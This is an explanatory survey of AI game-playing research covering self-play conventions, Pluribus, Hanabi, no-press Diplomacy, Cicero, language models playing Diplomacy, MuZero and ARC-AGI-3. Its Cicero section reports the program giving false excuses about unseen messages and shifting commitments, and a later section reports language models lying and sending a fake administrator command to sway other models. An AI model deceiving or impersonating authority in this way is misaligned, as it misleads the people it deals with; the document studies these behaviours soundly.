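A program trained by self-play can fail with a new partner even when there are only two players and they want the same thing. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each must keep left or right. Both score 1 if they follow the same rule and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, and also for both to keep right. Self-play will settle on one of these, but a program that has learned to keep left scores 0 with a partner that has learned to keep right. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a game with the same payoffs to show that two policies can each be optimal in training but fail when paired.

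In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten simulated drivers to reach destinations on a grid, with each driver seeing only its own surroundings. Separate training runs produced different conventions about which side of the road to use. Drivers did well with their training partners but worse with drivers from a group that used the other side.

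More training would not have solved this, because both groups had already learned to drive well. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead gave the program a few recorded actions from the group it would join, and rewarded it during self-play for matching them. The program then learned the right convention much more often, although the recordings were too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

### Four kinds of game

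"More than two players" therefore covers several different problems:

- many rivals, each playing alone, as in six-player poker;
- teams whose members share all their information, as in Dota 2;
- partners who hold separate information and cannot talk, as in the card game Hanabi;
- mixed motives, where players need allies but also compete with them, as in Diplomacy.

A Dota 2 match has ten heroes, but Brown and Sandholm count it as a two-player zero-sum game because teammates share one goal and can share all their information. A program such as OpenAI Five can therefore treat a team as one player.

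Two card players who share a goal but hold separate hands cannot be merged into a single player this way, because each must choose without seeing the other's cards.

### How Pluribus looks ahead

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. They aimed to beat professionals consistently rather than to reach an equilibrium.

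Pluribus first computes a blueprint strategy for the whole game, using self-play and counterfactual regret minimization. With six players, this method may not converge to an equilibrium, but it still guarantees that, in the long run, a player's average result in training is as good as the best fixed policy would have achieved.

Libratus had improved on its blueprint by searching to the end of the hand. According to PSC's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six*, that could never have worked for Pluribus, because the size of the game grows exponentially with the number of players. Pluribus had to stop its search early. As with the caller in the bluffing game, a search that treats the opponents' play as fixed can settle on a lopsided policy, which real opponents could exploit by changing their own.

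Pluribus allows for such switches. To search, it does the following:

1. It works out how likely it would have been to reach the present situation with each hand it might hold.
2. It builds a tree of the next few actions, considering between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision.
3. Where the tree stops, each player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses one of four policies for the rest of the hand without seeing what the others choose. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising.
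4. It computes a policy for the tree that covers every hand it might hold, then plays the action for the hand it has.

With three players left, step 3 gives 4³ = 64 combinations at each stopping point. A lopsided policy does badly in this calculation because an opponent can switch to a continuation that exploits it.

Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) compares this with about 15 million core hours for Libratus's strategies. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computing time would cost about $144, which covers one run of the finished method and excludes the research behind it. During play, Pluribus used 28 processor cores. It averaged 20 seconds a hand in games against itself, about twice as fast as professionals play.

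### Ten thousand hands

In June 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at the game. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study Pluribus's habits.

Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths, after a correction for luck like the one DeepStack's developers had used. A program that only broke even would do this well about 3% of the time. The 95% range for Pluribus's true advantage is about −1 to 97 thousandths, so 10,000 hands were barely enough to show that it was better than break-even.

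In another test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The program won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. If this test and the earlier one are independent, their combined result is about 2.9 standard errors above zero. A break-even program would do at least this well about 2 times in 1,000.

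Even so, a win at a six-player table shows less about how an AI compares with the best human than a win over one opponent does. The winnings at a table add up to zero, so the five professionals together lost 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, an average of about 10 thousandths each. The best of them may also have been winning, but nobody could tell, because the luck correction does not work for human players and their uncorrected results were too noisy.

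Pluribus was very probably better than these professionals as a group. That makes it the best candidate for a superhuman player in a game with more than two sides, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for Libratus.

### Does poker test the assumption?

Poker players can do little to help one another. They cannot make agreements, and a player who folds usually leaves the hand to the others. One commenter on *Let's Read* suggested that Pluribus succeeded because something close to an equilibrium is good enough when opponents hardly cooperate.

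MacQueen and Wright make this idea precise. They consider games in which a player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, one against each opponent:

*u*ᵢ = Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is player *i*'s policy and the payoffs in each pair add up to a constant. Self-play finds an equilibrium in such games, but the equilibrium may not be safe.

For example, suppose players B and C can each attack the other or attack A, and A can defend or relax. An attack on A wins a point from A if A relaxes and nothing if A defends. If B attacks A while C attacks B, C wins a point from B. If B and C both attack A, or attack each other, neither wins anything from the other.

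If B and C attack each other while A relaxes, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. B would win a point from A by attacking A, but lose one to C. But if B and C both attack A, A loses two points. A's equilibrium policy is therefore safe only as long as B and C keep fighting each other.

MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that an equilibrium of the whole game must be close to an equilibrium for each pair of players. They prove that when a game nearly meets both conditions, there is a limit on how much worse a policy learned by self-play can do against new opponents than it did in training. In experiments on Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, self-play led to policies in a part of the game that nearly met both conditions. Nobody has shown that the same is true of six-player hold'em, but if it is, that would explain why Pluribus did well without a guarantee.

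Poker therefore tests whether a program can handle several rivals at once, but it hardly tests whether the program can find allies or cope when others ally against it.

### Hanabi and dou dizhu

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards but their own, and players can tell one another about their cards only through limited hints. The team scores up to 25 points. Good players agree on conventions that let a hint mean more than its literal content.

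Sokota and colleagues adapted Ataraxos, their Stratego program, to Hanabi and set records with every number of players, over 10,000 games each:

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

These records compare Ataraxos's scores with those of earlier programs. In every game, all the players were copies of Ataraxos and used the same conventions. The scores show that self-play can find excellent conventions, but not that the program could play with a person or even a separately trained copy.

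In *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, a landlord with extra cards plays alone against two peasants, who are partners but cannot see each other's hands. The first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Over 10,000 deals, each played twice with the sides swapped, Ataraxos beat the strongest earlier program, PerfectDou, by an average score of 0.20 per deal and the older DouZero by 0.35. One program always controlled both peasants, so here too the partners had trained together. Sokota and colleagues report no matches against people in either game, so neither result shows superhuman play.

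### Diplomacy without talk

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe before 1914. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. On each turn, players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit may hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. A player may control up to 17 units with about 26 legal orders each, which makes about 26¹⁷, or 10²⁴, possible sets of orders.

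Players normally negotiate between turns. In the "no-press" version they cannot, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders. If a game ends in a draw, a player with *C* centres receives *C*² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, but with seven players, they can still gain a lot from an alliance.

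*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Facebook program trained entirely by self-play. On each turn, one network generates promising sets of orders for every player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium among these sets of orders. It also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units to find moves that the first network missed.

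The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. It played 26 games against leading human specialists, who had been allowed unlimited practice games against it. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, and won all 13 games as Austria. Its average strength in this version was superhuman, but another program trained to exploit it beat it in about 90% of games.

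In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on the company. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. An average player would score 14.3%:

| One player | The other six | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| First DORA run | Second DORA run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA run | First DORA run | 3.2% |

In Diplomacy, six copies of the program DORA easily beat a single outsider, but one copy scored below average when it played among programs that played like people. Even two versions of DORA trained in the same way from different random starting points could not work together.

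Bakhtin and colleagues trace the problem to orders that allies must coordinate. Suppose France and Germany both want to attack Austria. If each orders its army to support an attack by the other, neither attack takes place. The attack would work with either country leading and the other supporting, so self-play may settle on one plan while human players use the other. In the two-player version, DORA had no allies to coordinate with.

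Another cause was that DORA's policy did not fit the norms and expectations of potential human allies, according to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper on the later program Cicero. Experts who reviewed DORA's games against people found that it attacked too many neighbours at once and did not account for their wish to take revenge.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

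Imitating people would give a program their conventions, but programs trained only to imitate usually play worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL. A network first learns from recorded games to predict human moves. The program then looks for moves that score well, but pays a penalty for departing from that network's predictions. Player *i* maximizes

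*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(*π*) − *λ* · Σ *π*ᵢ(*a*) · log[*π*ᵢ(*a*) / *τ*ᵢ(*a*)]

Here *u*ᵢ(*π*) is the player's expected payoff under everyone's policies, *π*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that player *i* chooses action *a*, and *τ*ᵢ(*a*) is the probability that a human would. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The constant *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Once the calculation settles, the probability of each action is proportional to

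*τ*ᵢ(*a*) · exp[*Q*(*a*) / *λ*]

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B's expected score is 5 percentage points higher. With *λ* = 0.1, the program plays B about 15% of the time, close to the human rate. With *λ* = 0.01, it plays B about 94% of the time. If people never play B, neither does the program, however small *λ* is.

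DeepNash and Ataraxos used the same kind of penalty to stop their policies from cycling, but the policy they stayed close to did not come from people. AlphaStar stayed close to human play, mainly to learn faster. In Diplomacy, self-play cannot discover which convention people happen to use, but human games show it.

A program can stay close to human play without becoming weaker. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that adding a modest amount of search to a network trained to imitate people made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. In their strongest chess network, search raised prediction accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3%.

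### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into DORA's training and named the result Diplodocus. They used a range of *λ* values instead of one, to prepare the program for players who follow human habits closely as well as players who mostly play for points. Diplodocus itself plays with a low *λ*, looking for a strong reply to the roughly human behaviour it predicts from the others.

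A version that started self-play from a policy trained to imitate humans, but then trained without the penalty, still drifted away from human play. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% and 29% for two versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of *λ*.

The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that each game included a program but not which player it was, and they received an hourly wage so that they would have no reason to collude for prizes. Four programs played 50 games each, including BRBot, which had learned to exploit a model of human play. The ranking covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, and allows for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played:

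| Player | Rank | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human ranked fifth | 5 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus was clearly a much better partner for people than DORA. It was human-level at no-press Diplomacy, but it is uncertain whether it was better than the best people. Its lead over the human who played 57 games was five percentage points, with a standard error of about five. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not conclusively show a lead over the best human players, or even over BRBot.

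Three experts also reviewed a sample of the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", and another called it "very weak".

The tournament's anonymity helped the program. Bakhtin and colleagues had worried that people might unite to eliminate a known program as an obvious first target. But anonymity also removed part of the normal game, in which experienced players use what they know of one another's styles to decide whom to trust.

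## Negotiation in natural language

Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn, so a program that plays against people has to do so in ordinary language. Cicero, which Meta released in November 2022, was the first program to reach human level at the full game. It is less clear how much of its success came from negotiating.

### Why players talk

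The seven players negotiate in private, two at a time, and may say anything. Their orders are still secret and simultaneous, and no agreement is binding. For example, England can promise France and Germany help against each other and then help neither.

Players in Diplomacy have to negotiate because it is hard to gain ground alone. If two units contest a region with equal support, usually neither gets in. Two neighbours of similar strength can block each other for years unless one persuades a third player to lend support on the right turn.

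In the games covered so far, a program chose from a list of legal moves, even if the list was very long. People playing Diplomacy negotiate in free conversation, which has no such list. Earlier Diplomacy programs avoided the problem by negotiating instead in a code with fixed terms for alliances and moves, according to Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024).

A program cannot learn through self-play what people mean by their words. Suppose two copies of a program must agree on one of ten plans using ten code words. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match the words to the plans, and each works if both copies use it. Nothing in self-play favors the one that English speakers use. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in their paper on Cicero that earlier programs trained this way did well at their tasks using language that people could not interpret.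 The drivers who had to keep left or right faced the same difficulty with only two possible conventions.

Cicero therefore learned from people. The website webDiplomacy supplied 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in all.

### How Cicero chose its orders

Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A network trained on the human games estimates how likely a player is to give each set of orders, based on the board and on that player's conversation with Cicero. Cicero then adjusts the estimates with piKL, the method behind Diplodocus, to raise the probability of orders that would benefit the player giving them.

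This adjustment lets Cicero discount promises without a separate system for detecting lies. Suppose England promises to retreat, and people who write such messages retreat 80% of the time and attack 20%. If attacking would raise England's expected score by 10 percentage points, and piKL's constant *λ* is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 20% to 40%. If attacking would raise the score by 20 points, the predicted chance rises to 65%.

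Cicero makes a separate prediction for each player because the conversations are private. If it has agreed with Germany to attack France, it must not predict France's orders as if France knew about the agreement. Other players also make deals that Cicero cannot see. To allow for these, it draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its predictions and gives more weight to combinations whose orders tend to occur together.

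It then chooses the orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log *τ*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected score, from 0 to 1, and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversations. The second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has said, but only slightly. If keeping a promise is ten times as likely as breaking it under *τ*, breaking it needs to gain only 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score, to come out ahead.

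Bakhtin and colleagues show how conversation changes Cicero's plan in a position where Cicero, playing France, has proposed ending a fight with England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat, and pulls back its own forces. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England agrees only if Cicero also moves two armies away, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

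### From a plan to a message

Cicero next turns the plan into an intent, a set of orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. For itself, it uses the orders it currently plans to give. For the other player, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most from those the player might plausibly give. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the message may ask Italy for that support.

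A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, writes the message. It learned general English from internet text, then trained on the Diplomacy dialogue. The intent supplies the strategy, so the model mainly has to express it as a person would.

To train the model, the researchers needed to know the intent behind each human message. The orders players eventually gave were a poor guide, since people lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model, on cases where players seemed to be telling the truth, to infer the orders a message implied from that message and the conversation before it. In a small test, the inferred orders matched the message's content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

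Experts then judged messages written for 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even the best version contradicted the board in about one message in eight, so Cicero filters its messages before sending them. One group of filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter, for messages that contradict the intent, caught 65% of them but rejected 24% of all messages.

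Another filter estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejects those that would lower Cicero's expected score. Without it, Cicero might tell a player which of that player's territories it was about to attack. Experts preferred accepted messages to rejected ones 62% of the time, so the filter was better than chance but far from reliable.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits its latest plan.

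### Training without conversation

Cicero also improved its planning by playing against copies of itself, but the copies did not talk to one another. Bakhtin and colleagues judged that simulating the conversations would take an extremely large amount of computation. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game when it played against people. If seven copies each sent that many, a training game would need more than 900 messages, and the copies would have to plan again after each one.

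The researchers found a substitute in the human games. When allies agree on a joint attack, the agreement shows in their orders. A network trained to predict all seven players' orders together can therefore learn which moves people coordinate, without access to their conversations. During self-play, the researchers penalized Cicero's policy for deviating from this network's predictions.

By the two tests used here, Cicero plays well in a game with free conversation but did not learn to converse through play. It learned language from records of people's conversations. Its planner also models only how messages affect the current turn, so it cannot weigh a small advantage now against an ally's trust several game years later.

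### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Each negotiating period lasted five minutes, and a game took less than two hours. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

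Cicero's average score determines its opponents' average, because the six opponents shared whatever Cicero did not win. Cicero averaged 11.5 percentage points more than an average player's 14.3%. If its scores varied about as much from game to game as Diplodocus's did, the standard error would be about 4.5 points. Cicero was therefore very probably better than the average player in the league.

Cicero's league results make it human-level, but they don't show that it was better than the best people. One of the 18 people who played at least five games ranked above it, and the league was not a series against the world's leading players. Cicero also won a tournament within the league, but the tournament had only eight games and 21 participants, who were ranked by their three best results.

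The short negotiating periods probably also helped the program. It sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans or made no strategic sense, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure made people less likely to notice. Slower games involve longer and more detailed negotiations.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 24 games between people and Cicero, and report that Cicero won nearly all of them, including games against top players. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, or about four of the seven in each game. If every player were equally good, a copy of Cicero would win about 59% of the time. The copies may also have cooperated more easily with one another than with people, as copies of DORA did. *AI Finds A Way* groups Cicero with programs that play Diplomacy at superhuman levels, but neither set of games establishes that Cicero plays at that level.

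### How much the talk contributed

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the value of conversation in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, only three copies could send messages. The messages were ordinary Cicero dialogue in 60 games, only statements about game actions in 60, and random messages from old human games in the other 60.

Talking made little difference to Cicero's results. Copies that could talk gained the most when their messages were restricted to game actions, and even then they averaged only 0.2 more supply centres, with a 95% range of −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia, a country of middling strength, added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy rather than communication.

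The test is good evidence that Cicero's planning is strong without dialogue. Diplodocus, which uses similar planning, had also done well against people in games without dialogue. But copies of the same program already predict one another's moves in similar ways, so they need to talk less than strangers do. The test doesn't show how Cicero would do if it stayed silent while the people it played against talked to one another.

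Human players who talk more tend to do better. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. All eight were associated with gaining supply centres. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Winners used more of these tactics than losers even when both held the same number of centres. Successful players may still attract more conversation, so these figures don't show that the tactics caused the gains.

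The games between people and Cicero tested its communication more directly. Before each round of talks, people recorded the orders they planned to give. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a player as persuaded if the player then followed a suggestion that was not in that plan. By this measure, Cicero was less persuasive than people. It sent almost twice as many messages per player, but its messages were more transactional and did less to build alliances.

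People could also reliably identify Cicero in these games. In the original league, nobody said during a game that they suspected a program, and only one player raised the possibility afterwards. The results may differ because Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to look for a program.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* how communication could help it. When Cicero was about to act against a player, it often stopped writing to them. Its candidate messages were honest about the plan, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize and say it hadn't seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra recalls that this excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero repeated it with the same person, and that players often kept cooperating with it.

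Zijlstra recalls that people forgave a hostile move because they accepted a familiar human excuse. This benefit wasn't measured, and it could easily be absent from the games between copies. Cicero's planning probably accounts for most of its score, while its conversation kept people willing to cooperate with it.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. In a news article, *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, Cross (2026) repeats the opposing charge that Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep and broke alliances when that was most useful.

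Cicero's design mostly supports Bakhtin and colleagues for the current turn. Cicero bases its messages on the orders it plans to give at that moment. The researchers chose this approach because it helps Cicero coordinate with allies, and Zijlstra adds that frequent liars soon lose people's trust. Wongkamjan and colleagues also found Cicero less deceptive than its human opponents, who marked 318 of their own 7,395 messages as lies.

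Cicero may agree to support Germany, receive a message from England a minute later, and change its plan without telling Germany. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception even if the promise was sincere, because Germany may have acted on it.

Promises about later turns are harder to defend. Cicero plans only the current turn, and a network that imitates people generates the later orders in its intents. When Cicero promises support for next year, it has not planned either to give or to withhold that support. Saying that it never intended to keep such a promise is therefore accurate in a narrow sense, but wrongly suggests that it planned to betray the other player.

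Cicero's excuse that it had not seen messages was false, since it updates its plan after every message it receives. Zijlstra presumes that it learned the excuse from people, who often write something similar after a silence. Cicero was trained to describe its moves truthfully, but it still made false statements about other things.

The researchers also didn't tell the players that one of their opponents was a program, although the website told its users that it took part in AI research. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected that people who knew a program was playing would try to identify it and treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to find the program so they could attack it. The researchers told all the players after the study and asked permission before publishing their conversations.

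### Language models since Cicero

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and a large collection of human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could play the full game without special training. Their software describes the board in text, lists the legal orders, and lets the models exchange messages before they choose.

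Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The games ran until 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. A model earned one point for each supply centre it held at the end, plus one for each extra year it survived or, if it won early, each year remaining.

Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the models played without conversation, a lead that would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. When they could talk, the lead was only 0.65 points, well within the range of chance. The other players remained unusually friendly to o3 even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these friendships made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory.

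The models still made elementary errors, and the game software rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid. The models also tended to leave their units in place. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to require attacks, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 of 10 games to 9 of 10. A low score may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the model's ability.

In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six players who all regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The researchers also let Turkey send a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey. The fake command succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and improved relations more than twice as much. The recipients were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and few people would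 fall for such a command, so success at persuading models is weak evidence of skill at persuading people.

Other recent tests also match AI models against one another, so they do not show how any of them would do against a good human player. The media company Every ran dozens of games among leading language models, some lasting 36 hours, and describes unexpected and sometimes unsettling behaviour in *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* ranks 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a specially trained language model against Cicero, but in the version of the game without conversation.

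As of early December 2026, no language model is known to have played a series of full Diplomacy games against strong human players. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so current models would probably do better.

Tests in other settings suggest that language models can bargain and deceive. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models negotiate about as well as business students, and that some lie often, at rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described matches among models at Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team must deceive everyone else. Patel found that the models could carry out and expose elaborate joint bluffs, but were still limited in planning far ahead.

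## Rules the player is not told

Cicero had to learn from people what their messages meant, but its developers built the rules of Diplomacy into the program. Almost every other system described so far also had a complete set of rules to work from. A player can lack that knowledge in three different ways:

- The program does not receive the rules, but it can practise the game for as long as it likes.
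- The player meets a new game and has to work out the rules, and sometimes the goal, while playing it.
- The rules change after the player has learned them.

With unlimited practice, a program can learn to play a game well without being told the rules, and one reached superhuman strength this way in 2019. It is much harder to show that a program is superhuman at a game it has just started playing, or at one whose rules have just changed.

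### MuZero's three functions

The 2019 program was MuZero, which DeepMind built as a successor to AlphaZero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain that AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places: to find the position after each move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search relies instead on three functions that a neural network learns together:

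- The representation function *h* turns what the program has seen so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state: *s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any points scored: (*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result: (*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ).

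Here *k* is the number of imagined moves. The hidden state only has to contain enough information to predict good moves, points and results. It need not be a picture of the board, and it may be impossible to reconstruct the board from it. So MuZero never learns the rules in a form anyone could read.

To choose a move, the program does the following:

1. It applies *h* to the current position to get the first hidden state.
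2. It walks down the tree of imagined moves, choosing among them with almost the same formula as AlphaZero.
3. When it comes to a move it has not yet tried, it uses *g* to compute the next hidden state and *f* to evaluate it, then adds the result to the averages along the path.
4. After 800 walks, it plays one of the moves it visited most.

To train, the program starts from a position in a stored game and gives *g* the next five moves played. It then adjusts all three functions so that, at each step, the predicted move probabilities are closer to those the search produced, the predicted points are closer to those awarded in the game, and the predicted result is closer to the real one.

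AlphaZero had to apply the real rules roughly 800 times to choose each move, while MuZero needs them only once, to carry out the move it has chosen.

### MuZero's results

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although its network did less computation for each position. It was trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move. When given ten seconds, it still played Go as well as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, so errors in MuZero's learned functions did not ruin searches a hundred times longer than those in training. The evidence that MuZero is superhuman at these games is indirect, as it is for AlphaZero.

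Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, from images of the screen. Researchers usually score these games on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which does not plan ahead. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 games. Planning helped less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned functions were less accurate.

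The Atari scores do not establish superhuman play in the sense used here, because the testers were not the best players in the world. A median also does not show how the program performed in the games where it did worst.

### What MuZero still received

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero needs no knowledge of the rules. That is a fair description of its search, but the system as a whole still depended on the rules in several ways:

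- **Legal moves in the real position.** At the start of each search, the program ruled out illegal moves. It did not do this for imagined positions, where the network learned to avoid moves that never occurred in its training games.
- **The true score.** In board games, the program received +1, 0 or −1 at the end. In Atari games, it received the points as it earned them.
- **Practice under the real rules.** In each board game, the program trained on a store of its latest million games, all played on an exact simulator. In Atari it used 20 billion frames per game, which is over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A more economical version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and had a median score of 731%.
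- **A longer memory in chess.** The network saw the last 100 positions in chess, but only eight in Go and shogi, because some draws in chess depend on what happened many moves earlier. The researchers had to know the rules to make that choice.

MuZero searched without an exact simulator but still trained with one. Its design did not account for chance events or hidden information, because *g*, its learned dynamics function, predicts a single next state for each move.

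### Learning a game while playing it

A person can often work out a simple video game in a few minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI systems can do the same. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark has 135 original puzzle games. The foundation has published 25 of them and keeps the other 110, which are harder, for testing.

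Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player gets no instructions. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it must discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

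The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent exploring. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for level *l* and the AI system needs *a*, its score for a game with *L* levels is

Σ *l* · min[1.15, (*h* / *a*)²] / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

where the sum covers the levels it completes. The score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model finishes the first three of six levels and uses twice as many actions as a person on each. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) / 21 × 1/4, or about 7%. Thinking costs nothing under this formula, however long it takes.

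The human baseline comes from members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. For each level, *h* is roughly the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

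### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

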